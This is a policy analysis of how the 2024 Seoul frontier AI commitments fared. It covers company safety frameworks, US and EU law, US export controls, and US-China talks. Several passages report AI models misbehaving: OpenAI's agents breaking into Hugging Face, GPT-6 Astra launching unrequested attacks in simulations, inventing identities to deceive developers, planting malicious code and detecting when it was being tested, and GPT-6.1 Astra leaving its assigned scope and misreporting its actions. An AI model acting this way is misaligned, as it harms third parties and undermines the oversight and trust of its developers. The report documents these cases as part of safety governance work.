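Williams and Freund eventually came to see the rewrite more favourably, because they prefer an honest policy to a promise Anthropic would not have kept. They also value the new Risk Reports, in which the company assesses the overall danger of its models, including some it uses only internally, every three to six months. The Future of Life Institute disagreed and told Anthropic to reverse the change.

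Both can be right, because they address different questions. The public probably learns more about Anthropic's intentions and models from the new policy. But Anthropic promised restraint as well as openness in Seoul, and more openness cannot replace a promise to stop. Anthropic also rewrote the policy, in its own words, "before we reach these higher levels", just when a threshold would have begun to constrain it.

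### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

The other three companies kept more of the form of their promises. METR describes two danger levels in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A model with "High" capability, such as one that gives novices real help in making a known biological weapon, needs adequate safeguards before release. A "Critical" model, such as one that could help an expert create a dangerous new threat, needs them during development. Google DeepMind has "Critical Capability Levels" for misuse, for AI that speeds up AI research, and for models that pursue goals of their own. Meta said it would stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if the company could not reduce the risk.

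All three left themselves room to do less if competitors are careless. The second version of OpenAI's framework, from April 2025, allows the company to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI would have to confirm the release, announce the change and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of the planned measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

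Meta's exception is in its definition of the threshold, which a model crosses only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a competitor's model already made the same attack possible, Meta could release a model that it would otherwise have had to stop.

These clauses are sensible in one respect, because one company's restraint may achieve little if a dangerous ability is already freely available. But the clauses can trigger one another. One reckless release gives OpenAI a reason to relax, the two releases together give Google DeepMind a stronger reason, and safety across the industry could fall towards the level of its least careful member. OpenAI's rule that it must stay ahead of the rival on safety would slow this down but not prevent it. The signatories agreed to none of this in Seoul, where each company promised to respect its own limits regardless of the others.

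By mid-2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support a pause. But according to the Future of Life Institute, each wanted the other major developers, in China as well as the United States, to stop at the same time under terms that everyone could verify. None of them defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide when to end it.

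The institute also asked who inside a company can block a release. At OpenAI, senior leaders can override the group that advises on safety. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear whether anyone could stop a release without the executives' agreement. There was also progress, as Google DeepMind updated its framework to cover manipulation and the company's internal use of its models, and Meta added provisions on loss of control. Some of these updates came as legal deadlines approached in the United States and the European Union, so they are weak evidence that the Seoul commitments were still having an effect.

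### The models OpenAI held back

OpenAI's framework was tested in August 2026, when the company announced that it "cannot rule out" critical hacking abilities in its next model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements (Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026)). Its earlier models had only reached the High level, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Delays Next Major AI Model 'Astra' Over Critical Hacking Concerns* (2026).

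OpenAI acted without proof of danger, as it had with its biological safeguards in 2025, but this time it acted during development, as its rules for the Critical level require. It also accepted a delay that its main rival did not. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic had insisted days earlier that its own safety measures were solid enough for it not to slow down.

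OpenAI's motives were mixed, though. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and the company had taken a week to discover it. It then stopped training new models for two weeks to improve its monitoring and isolate its test environments. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that this stop and the extra safety work had delayed Astra by some weeks. After such an embarrassment, OpenAI would have had good reason to be careful even if it had never made any commitments.

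OpenAI released the model in early September with new protections. According to its safety overview, the company monitors the model's full course of action, including its written reasoning, and an evaluation of the model's behaviour can now block even internal use. Later that month, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out attacks in simulations that nobody had asked for, more often than earlier OpenAI models had. It invented identities to deceive software developers and delivered malicious code to open-source projects. It often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had described as real.

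OpenAI went further on 28 September, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, who leads the company's work on safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One measured whether it stayed within the scope it had been given, and the other whether it reported its actions truthfully (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*).

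The decision was expensive. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes how OpenAI announced it a day before its annual developer conference, and how some users promised to switch to Anthropic. The announcement was not an easy way to create excitement either, because investors had been reacting badly to news about unsafe models. OpenAI still plans to build later versions on the same base model while it tries to correct the faults.

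OpenAI's decision not to deploy a model that it considered too risky is only loosely connected to the Seoul promise. In the version of OpenAI's framework that METR examined in December 2025, the company tracked three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. The list did not include deception or disobedience, so OpenAI seems to have acted on a broader standard of its own. The August delay of GPT-6 Astra is a better example of a company following its framework.

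In a similar case, Anthropic restricted access in 2026 to its Mythos model, which had found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software, even though the company had removed cyber operations from its policy in February. Both companies did more than their frameworks required, which is reassuring about their judgement in these cases. It also means that nobody could have predicted either decision from the frameworks, and that the companies could decide differently next time without breaking a promise.

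Jackson concludes that OpenAI made the right decision but should never have been the one to make it. The company with the best model on the market earns the most, so those that are behind have the strongest reason to ignore a problem. Without a public body that can refuse a release, everyone depends on the good intentions of companies under pressure to be reckless, and the Seoul commitments had this weakness from the start.

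### The company pledges in Delhi

AI companies made new voluntary promises at the Delhi summit in February 2026, but these covered different subjects from the Seoul commitments. The companies agreed to share anonymised data on how people use AI, so that governments can study its effects on jobs and skills, and to improve the testing of models across languages and cultures. Testing in more languages has some value for safety, because safeguards worked slightly less well outside English in the network's joint tests.

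The Delhi pledges contain no thresholds for severe risk and no promise to hold back a dangerous model, so they neither renewed nor replaced the Seoul commitments. Those voluntary commitments still apply to the signatories, but governments have stopped asking about them. In Seoul, the companies had agreed to publish their frameworks by the next summit. The Delhi summit, held a year after that deadline, set no comparable date for Mistral, Zhipu and the others to catch up.

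### Disclosure survived better than restraint

The Seoul commitments have survived, though less well than the International AI Safety Report or the safety institute network. No signatory appears to have formally withdrawn, and the leading American companies still publish and revise their safety frameworks, but eight of the 20 signatories never produced a full one.

The frameworks have had mixed results in practice. The main ones still deal with severe risks, and they have led companies to add safeguards before release and, in OpenAI's case, to slow down to its own disadvantage. Anthropic's Risk Reports go beyond what the companies promised in Seoul. But as their models became more dangerous, the firms closest to the frontier weakened the promise to stop, which was the part that could have constrained a company against its interests. Legislators can still copy the original wording, which is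 now stricter than the policies of several companies that signed it.

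## Have the surviving pieces been used to write binding rules?

Binding rules on frontier AI now apply in the European Union and California, and similar laws take effect in New York and Illinois in January 2027. Most of what companies promised in Seoul appears in these rules in some form. The International AI Safety Report's contribution to the Californian law is documented. The influence of the Seoul commitments is less well documented, because the people who wrote similar duties into law rarely named them. The network of institutes has contributed almost nothing.

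The most drastic limit so far came in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, apparently without using any of the three summit products.

### What the rules require

California's SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025, works mainly by requiring large AI developers to publish their own safety frameworks for catastrophic risks and comply with them. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but most of its duties, including this one, fall on those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

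A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision; or escape the control of its developer or user. These dangers are close to the ones that worried governments at Bletchley.

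When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. It sends the state's emergency office a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. It must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

If a company said in its framework that outside biologists would test every new model, then skipped the tests to release one sooner, it would risk only bad publicity under the Seoul commitments. Under SB 53, California's attorney general could sue it for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue even for the smallest company in this group.

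New York's RAISE Act covers developers above the same revenue threshold and gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 is similar but also requires yearly independent audits from 2028, which no other state does, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

The EU's AI Act obliges providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from theft. The code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure these models. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign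 must meet the Act's duties in some other way.

The table compares these rules with the Seoul commitments. A dash means it is unclear whether the law contains a specific duty.

| Seoul promise | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Duty | Duty | Duty | Duty to adopt one and notify the AI Office |
| Assess risks before release | Duty to publish summaries of assessments | – | – | Duty; full assessment before a model goes on the market |
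| Set thresholds for severe risk | Duty to describe them | – | – | Duty; tiers must be measurable |
| Explain the safeguards | Duty, including protection against theft | Duty | – | Duty, including protection against theft |
| Do not develop or deploy if safeguards fail | Only if the company's own framework includes this | – | – | Duty |
| Assign responsibility inside the company | Duty to describe internal governance | – | – | Duty |
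| Explain the role of outsiders | Duty to describe it; no audit | – | Independent audit every year from 2028 | Duty to describe it |
| Explain changes to the framework | Within 30 days | – | – | Record of changes, with reasons |
| *Not promised in Seoul:* report incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | – | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Who is covered** | Above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue | Above $500 million revenue | Large frontier developers | Normally above 10^25 operations |
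| **Maximum fine** | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | – | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | Duties August 2025; fines August 2026 |

SB 53's main addition to the Seoul commitments is a requirement to report critical incidents. In Seoul, companies had promised only to work towards sharing information. But SB 53 defines a critical incident narrowly. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might not have counted, since there is no sign that anyone was hurt. OpenAI would have had to report it only if the agents had also deceived the company in a way that made a catastrophe more likely.

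### The promise to stop

In the most demanding of the Seoul commitments, companies promised not to develop or deploy a model whose risks could not be kept within limits. California came close to making this promise law with SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. It would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. SB 53, which Wiener wrote as a narrower replacement, contains no such ban.

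Legislators narrowed the bill further before passing it. They removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and made risk assessments of internal models confidential. New York's maximum fine for a first violation also fell to $1 million, from $10 million in the bill its legislature passed in 2025.

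Under SB 53, a company's promise to stop can still become enforceable, but only if the company has put it in its framework. This gives companies a reason to promise less. A company can later change its framework without anyone's permission, but it has to publish the new version and justify the change, much as the Seoul signatories had agreed to do.

In September 2025, Anthropic supported California's SB 53 in a letter to the legislature, arguing that without a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety programmes. Five months later, less than eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its own promise to pause. It gave reasons other than the law, and there is no evidence that the law caused the change. But the law could not prevent it, and California now enforces the weaker version of Anthropic's commitments.

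Of the four sets of rules, only Europe's is known to combine the promise to stop with a public body that can enforce it. Under the code's safety and security chapter, which the Future of Life Institute has put online as *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company decides before release whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable. If they are not, the company has to add safeguards and reassess the model before going ahead. It sets its own criteria but must justify them to the AI Office. The AI Act also allows the Commission to require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

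### How the safety report reached California's law

Newsom said in his veto message that rules for AI had to rest on "empirical evidence and science", and he asked a group of experts to provide that evidence. The group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in June 2025. The California report states that it builds "directly upon" the International AI Safety Report in describing what AI could do and how it could cause harm. It also adopts that report's division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

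They also took up the safety report's "evidence dilemma" of whether to act early or wait. They proposed laws that would produce evidence by requiring companies to disclose their safety practices and report incidents, and by allowing outsiders to examine models. Disclosure became the basis of SB 53.

Legislators cite the Californian report twice in the findings at the start of the law. They do not cite the International AI Safety Report, but they warn in one finding of "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". Bommasani and colleagues had used nearly the same words to summarise what the safety report found about risks for which evidence was growing. The Assembly committee's staff cited the safety report directly and often, for the three types of risk, the dilemma and particular dangers such as attacks on power grids. Tanner and colleagues, in an account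 of a private discussion among experts, describe the law's incident reporting as drawing on both reports.

This process fits the channel claim. A governor wanted evidence, and an international assessment was ready four months after his veto. Scholars at Stanford and Berkeley could have reviewed the research themselves, but they would have needed more time, and their conclusions might have carried less weight. Still, the safety report was used more to justify the law than to write it, and the law's duties came from other sources.

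### Did the Seoul commitments supply the duties?

Bommasani and colleagues named the Seoul commitments three times, first among existing policies that call for openness towards the public and, in more detail, towards governments, and then on safety practices and on protecting models from theft. They advised lawmakers to align new rules with existing ones where appropriate, but found that all existing approaches left important gaps. So the experts who shaped SB 53 knew the commitments and treated them as one source among several.

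After that, the references to Seoul stop. According to the law's findings, the major developers made safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but the findings don't cover how the practice spread. The committee's staff listed SB 1047, the EU's AI Act and the Californian report as the bill's inspirations.

SB 53's supporters said they were turning voluntary promises into law. *What They Are Saying*, a press release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, names Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as companies that had promised to test their models and establish safety protocols, and states that the bill "codifies these voluntary commitments". Encode AI (2025), an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, had used almost the same phrase in July. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* also describes the law as an attempt to make years of corporate promises enforceable.

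None of them said which promises they meant. The promises probably included those made in Seoul, because all four companies had signed there and a published protocol for severe risks is closer to the Seoul text than to the earlier promises to the White House. But in 2024 Wiener's office had made the same claim about SB 1047, which he had introduced that February, three months before Seoul. So the idea of legally requiring safety protocols cannot have come from the summit, though the summit may have made it easier to defend.

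There is some evidence that the Seoul commitments made SB 53 easier to pass. Anthropic told the committee that the bill would formalise what it and other leading developers already did. Three business groups opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. In the objections the committee published, they criticised the fines, reporting schedule, trade secret protections and whistleblower rules, but did not argue that companies could not write a safety framework. The Seoul commitments would have weakened that argument.

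For New York and Illinois, the only evidence of Seoul's influence is resemblance. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) observes that California's SB 53 mirrored the New York bill, and officials in the two states have since coordinated on how to define an AI incident. Lawmakers were evidently borrowing from each other. If Seoul's wording reached New York or Illinois, it probably came through California or the companies' frameworks, but nobody has documented this.

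One detail of Newsom's veto of SB 1047 supports the less favourable view that voluntary work delayed binding law. He cited the US AI Safety Institute, now CAISI, which was developing guidance on national security risks, as an example of a scientific approach. His main objection was that the bill singled out models by size and cost, and he wrote that California should not wait for a catastrophe. But he rejected binding rules while pointing to an institute that had no power to impose them, and the law he signed a year later was weaker than SB 1047.

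The state laws may not last either. Pillsbury, a law firm, reported in June 2026 that members of both parties had circulated a draft federal law that would temporarily override some state AI laws. SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law.

### The European code

The duties in the AI Act itself do not come from the Seoul commitments. Negotiators agreed on the Act's substance in December 2023, and European governments gave it their final approval on 21 May 2024, the day companies signed the commitments in Seoul. The commitments could have influenced only the code of practice, on which work began in October 2024.

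Under Article 56 of the Act, those drafting codes must take international approaches into account. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), whose drafting was led by independent experts, counts standards and measurements developed by AI safety institutes among these approaches. It also proposes "if-then" requirements, under which a model with a certain capability needs certain safeguards. The drafters therefore had documented permission to use the summits' work, but this does not prove that they used any particular text.

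The wording of the final code is stronger evidence, though not proof. In Seoul, companies agreed to explain "how, if at all," outsiders such as governments were involved in assessing risk, as AGORA records. Under the code, they describe "whether and, if so, by what process" input from outsiders, including governments, affects their decisions to proceed. The code also resembles the Seoul text on thresholds. Its risk tiers must be measurable and based on capabilities, and companies may add risk estimates and other measures.

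These are unusual points to share, especially the one about outsiders. METR sets clauses from the code and SB 53 beside matching passages from companies' frameworks, many of them written to meet the Seoul deadline, but does not claim that one text came from another. The recitals of the code's safety chapter, where drafters explain its principles, do not mention any summit text.

The best evidence is testimony. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group that drafted the code's rules on technical safeguards, and he also led the International AI Safety Report. One of his deputies, Daniel Privitera, was the report's lead writer. He and his co-authors credited the summit commitments in their memo of February 2025, halfway through the drafting. He was in a position to know, but he was also defending the summits.

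The same people also connect Europe with California. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of the Californian report, vice-chaired the code's group on transparency and copyright. Anka Reuel also worked on both documents, and Bengio commented on a draft of the Californian report before publicly supporting SB 53. These overlaps fit the part of the channel claim about contacts. They also make it hard to isolate the influence of any single text, because experts who know one another's work may write similar rules without copying from Seoul. Bengio was prominent enough that he could have advised both governments without the summits.

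The Seoul commitments included the idea of intolerable risk, which the White House promises lacked, so its presence in later rules is a more specific sign of Seoul's influence. California's SB 53 includes only part of the idea. Developers must describe how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but not what level of risk they would refuse to accept. The European code includes all of it, because companies must set criteria for acceptable risk and act on them. On this evidence, Seoul is more likely to have influenced the European code than SB 53.

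Meta signed the Seoul commitments but refused in July 2025 to sign the EU's code of practice, arguing that it went beyond the AI Act. The commitments may make it awkward for a company to reject similar rules, but they did not stop Meta from doing so.

The network of institutes had almost no visible influence on the rules in California or Europe. Under SB 53, incident reports go to California's emergency office, and CAISI has no role. In Europe, the chairs of the code's safety chapter cited Britain's AISI, which has no rules to enforce, as a model because it had used high pay and fast hiring to recruit leading experts from AI companies. They wanted the AI Office to do the same and to have 100 people working on AI safety. This was useful advice on staffing a regulator, but it didn't supply a binding limit.

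One California requirement could give the network a role. Large developers there must describe how they take account of international standards and best practice, and they could cite the network's guidance on testing, though it is limited.

### A claim about Chinese law

The safety report may also have influenced Chinese law. According to Tanner and colleagues, participants in a discussion that Brookings co-organised in July 2026 said that Chinese AI law includes the categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk from the "international safety reports". If so, China has used the report in law while the United States no longer backs it.

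The claim is worth following up, but it is too vague to rely on without a named law or a drafting record. The participants spoke anonymously and may have meant China's AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version, from September 2025, divides risks into those inherent in the technology, those from its application and those that follow from its wider use. This division is similar, but the framework is guidance rather than law, and three such categories are an obvious way to sort the subject.

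### The executive order that put other agencies in charge

On 2 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed executive order 14409 on AI and cybersecurity. The channel claim would predict a role for CAISI at that time, because new models had become good enough at hacking to worry the government and CAISI already had testing agreements with the leading American developers.

The order gave the lead to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. NIST, the parent body of CAISI, is only among those they consult. The text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a procedure that the agencies had 60 days to build:

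1. The agencies develop classified benchmarks for a model's hacking abilities and a threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building meets that definition. The head of the NSA decides.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose these partners together, so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure before others get the model.

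Every step is voluntary for the developer, and the order rules out using it to create a mandatory licence, so it is not a limit in the sense of the third test. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) stresses how extensive a system the order still sets up, and calls it the administration's first direct engagement with testing frontier models before release. That description overlooks CAISI, whose staff had already been doing such tests under the same administration.

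Early access for governments and thresholds set with their input are familiar ideas from the summits, but the order mentions neither Bletchley nor Seoul. Its threshold covers only hacking, not biological weapons or loss of control. Because the benchmarks are classified, other countries' institutes cannot easily compare them with their own, and legislators cannot copy them. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

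There are ordinary reasons to choose the NSA, which knows far more about hacking than a small standards institute and already handles secrets. CAISI's tests may have accustomed companies to showing the government unreleased models, which would be a real but indirect contribution. Even so, the order is evidence against the idea that a government in a hurry will turn to the institute it has prepared, because CAISI was available and the government asked others to lead.

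### The export controls on Anthropic

Ten days later, the government went beyond voluntary access. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models and did not let them return until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

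Export controls let the department require a licence before a company supplies sensitive technology to foreigners. Officials usually apply them to goods such as advanced chips. They can have a much wider effect on an AI model offered over the internet, because the company cannot easily be sure that no foreigner is using it. The simplest way to comply may be to switch the model off for everyone, including customers at home.

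Within days, the government took a frontier model off the market against the developer's wishes, something no summit text had brought about in more than two years. It used powers that Congress had created for other purposes. There is no sign that officials relied on the Seoul commitments or the International AI Safety Report. CAISI belongs to the same department, so its tests could have informed the decision, but no public evidence shows that they did.

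This counts against the strong form of the channel claim, because a government with broad enough powers can evidently act in time without any of the summit products. But this advantage is specific to the United States, because most of the leading developers are American and few other governments could shut down a frontier model worldwide by restricting exports.

The ban was also imposed without preparation, with no published threshold for Anthropic to consult in advance and no rule on how long it would last. Lawfare's analysis describes the result as a licensing system in practice, ten days after an order that had disclaimed one. After the hold on Anthropic's Fable 5, many partner governments in Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on technology supply chains, wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models, according to Tanner and colleagues.

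A law with known thresholds, public tests and a right of appeal would have avoided much of this, and the summits' work could help governments write one. This is a more modest case for the channel claim, since a government that is worried enough can still impose a crude limit without that work.

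## Do the surviving pieces connect the United States and China?

The US government could take Anthropic's models off the market in June 2026 because Anthropic is an American company. It has no such power over a model built in China, and the Chinese government has none over Anthropic. An international limit on frontier AI therefore needs both governments. According to the UN panel's figures, cited by Tanner and colleagues, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15 per cent.

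The surviving pieces give the American and Chinese governments little contact. The United States no longer backs the International AI Safety Report, China has never belonged to the network of safety institutes, and none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments has published a safety framework. The two governments began talking directly about AI in September 2026, but through trade and finance officials, and neither has said it used anything from the summits.

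### Who takes part in what

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Signed | Signed |
| Bletchley session on testing, 2023 | Took part | Not on the list |
| Seoul leaders' and ministers' texts, 2024 | Signed both | Signed neither |
| Paris declaration, 2025 | Did not sign | Signed |
| Delhi declaration, 2026 | Signed | Signed |
| International AI Safety Report, first edition | Nominated an adviser | Nominated an adviser |
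| International AI Safety Report, 2026 edition | No nominee | Nominated an adviser |
| The network | Member | Not a member |
| Companies that signed the Seoul commitments | 11 | 3 |
| Those with a published safety framework | 9 | 0 |

The United States and China have endorsed the same summit text only twice, at Bletchley and in Delhi, and only the Bletchley text deals with severe risks.

The most useful remaining contact is between scientists. Chinese advisers and American researchers still contribute to the International AI Safety Report. But an American negotiator could not present the report to Beijing as something both governments accept.

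The Seoul commitments could have given negotiators existing promises to build on if leading companies in both countries had published the level of risk they would refuse to accept. But an American official who opposes limits can point out that no Chinese signatory has said publicly what it would refuse to release, and a Chinese official can reply that the leading American companies have weakened their promises since Seoul.

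### China's counterpart to the safety institutes

China's nearest equivalent to AISI and CAISI is an AI Safety Association, which brings together several testing centres in Beijing and Shanghai. According to RUSI's commentary on the Paris summit, the association's experts attended and called for cooperation on reducing risks. So Chinese testers used the summit to approach their foreign colleagues, even though Paris did less for safety than the other summits.

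There is no sign that it led to joint work. No Chinese institution appears among those that ran, translated or graded the network's three joint tests. In July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, launched its own initiative at a United Nations event in Geneva, asking organisations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for testing AI models. The network's members met in Seoul the same month to complete their guidance. The world may therefore get two sets of testing practices, one from the network and one from China.

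In the network's pilot, even the American and British teams got different results on the same test. American and Chinese testers have never compared their methods in this way, which would matter for any joint limit based on test scores. They would also have more reason than the Americans and British to suspect each other when their results differed.

The obvious remedy would be to invite China into the network, but the United States would probably object, since CAISI says it takes part to "counter authoritarian influence". Singapore could act as a go-between. It led much of the network's testing and, according to RUSI's commentary, has already helped Eastern and Western powers work together on cybersecurity, though acting as a go-between has become harder.

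The commentary also suggests that China, the United States and Britain could begin cooperating by sharing ways to secure models against theft and misuse, while still competing to build the best model. Each has far more computer systems to protect than any criminal or terrorist group, and all three would lose if such a group got hold of a model that could shut down a power grid. The argument is weaker for attacks by governments, because each state may want to keep the same abilities for use against the others.

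### What the US government says

The American position on international institutions has been fairly steady since early 2025. According to a Times report cited in RUSI's commentary, American officials insisted that the Paris declaration not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The final text covered the environment and the United Nations, and the United States did not sign it. This evidence is second-hand, but it would explain the refusal better than anything in Vance's speech. The United States did sign the Delhi declaration, which left out the United Nations dialogue on AI.

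EconoTimes' *UK Plans to Center AI in 2027 G20 Presidency* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the White House still held the view Michael Kratsios stated in Delhi, that the United States totally rejects global governance of AI. The administration nonetheless continues to attend some of the meetings it criticises. In July it sent Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, to the United Nations dialogue, where she spoke about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty.

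President Trump has been less consistent about working with China:

- On 24 September, before he met President Xi Jinping at the White House, he said he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice (Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026)).
- By 26 September, his government had announced a dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI.
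- On 29 September, he said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, because it would hurt American companies (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).
- On 19 November, after another meeting with Xi, he told NBC it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that the two had not defined them. The same day he said he would not allow strong regulation (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)).

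Some of this may be improvisation, but most of it makes sense if the administration accepts warnings about accidents and rejects limits on what American companies may build. Such a policy would allow a hotline with Beijing but not the kind of limit the channel claim is about.

### What China says

The Chinese government presents itself as more willing than the US government to make rules. In May 2026 a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that the two "leading AI powers" needed to work together to promote AI development and improve its governance (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards at the White House in September while Trump resisted curbs. In November Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together more to guard against safety risks and keep AI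 under human control (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)).

These statements are hard to reconcile with Trump's claim that China opposes guardrails too. But they require little of China. None of them proposes a particular limit or offers to hold back a Chinese model, and Guo mentioned development before governance. China is behind in computing power, so it would also gain more than the United States from rules that slowed the leader. Some Americans will therefore read Xi's appeals as tactics, and some Chinese commentators read Washington's interest in talks the same way. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), published a week before the September meeting, describes the result in the rest of its headline: "They each see the other as the problem".

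### Three forums beside the summits

While the summits moved away from severe risks, three other groups took up parts of international AI policy. Only the one at the United Nations includes both the United States and China.

**The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance** first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was the first international AI forum to bring all 193 member states together with companies, academics and campaign groups. The agenda had four themes: the opportunities and implications of AI, the gap between rich and poor countries, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights and oversight. The UN scientific panel's first report informed the discussion, so severe risks did come up.

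They were not most governments' priority, however. In consultations before the meeting, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions, governments were the only group whose first priority was capacity-building, or helping countries develop and use AI. Most other groups put safety first. Experts at a private discussion that Brookings helped to organise later that month were broadly positive about the meeting, and some saw it as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape AI governance. Others found it abstract. The dialogue may be short-lived, because the General Assembly has so far approved only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

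**The World AI Cooperation Organization** is a Chinese project that Premier Li Qiang proposed in 2025. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement. That total probably includes China, since Asia Times (2026) counts 28 partners, mainly from the Global South. Chinese officials describe the organisation as a place for countries to cooperate more closely on innovation, and its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. At the same conference, China's planning agency published an action plan covering eight areas, including "security governance", computing and open technology. Nothing made public so far commits the organisation to work on biological weapons, loss of control or the testing of frontier models.

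The US State Department launched **Pax Silica** in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Ten partners, including Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union, joined at its second summit in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. The United States and 34 other countries also signed a statement there supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. China is not a member, and much of the group's purpose is to reduce members' dependence on China.

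Pax Silica does not deal with severe risk, but one of its projects could help limit the computing power used for frontier models, a use its founders do not mention. The State Department plans a system that would record where chips and AI equipment come from and speed them through customs, beginning with a trial in Panama's ports. A limit on computing power would need reliable records of where the chips are, but China would hardly trust records kept by a group that the United States leads and China cannot join.

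| Forum | Participants | United States | China | Severe risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Global Dialogue | 193 states, companies, academics and others | Took part, at working level | UN member | Part of one theme in four |
| World AI Cooperation Organization | 29 founding signatories | Not a member | Founder | No specific work announced |
| Pax Silica | 24 signatories | Leader | Not a member | No |
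| Direct US-China talks | Two governments | Yes | Yes | Incidents and testing before release |

Countries that want influence over AI now have to divide their time among these groups and the summits. The two smaller groups are rivals, and each offers its members technology and investment. These benefits give governments more reason to join than a discussion of thresholds would, but they do nothing to bring the United States and China into the same talks.

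### The direct talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials held one round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, under President Biden. Nothing comparable happened in Trump's second term until May 2026, when he visited Beijing and agreed with Xi to restart the talks. Specialists had modest expectations. Junmin Wang, a sociologist who contributed to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, called the visit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology.

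The first round took place that September in the United States, just before Xi's visit to Washington. According to China's Ministry of Commerce, it was part of the eighth round of the two countries' economic and trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). AI safety was therefore handled mostly by the officials in charge of tariffs. This gives the talks regular meetings and officials with direct access to both presidents, but a trade dispute over soybeans or rare earths could interrupt them.

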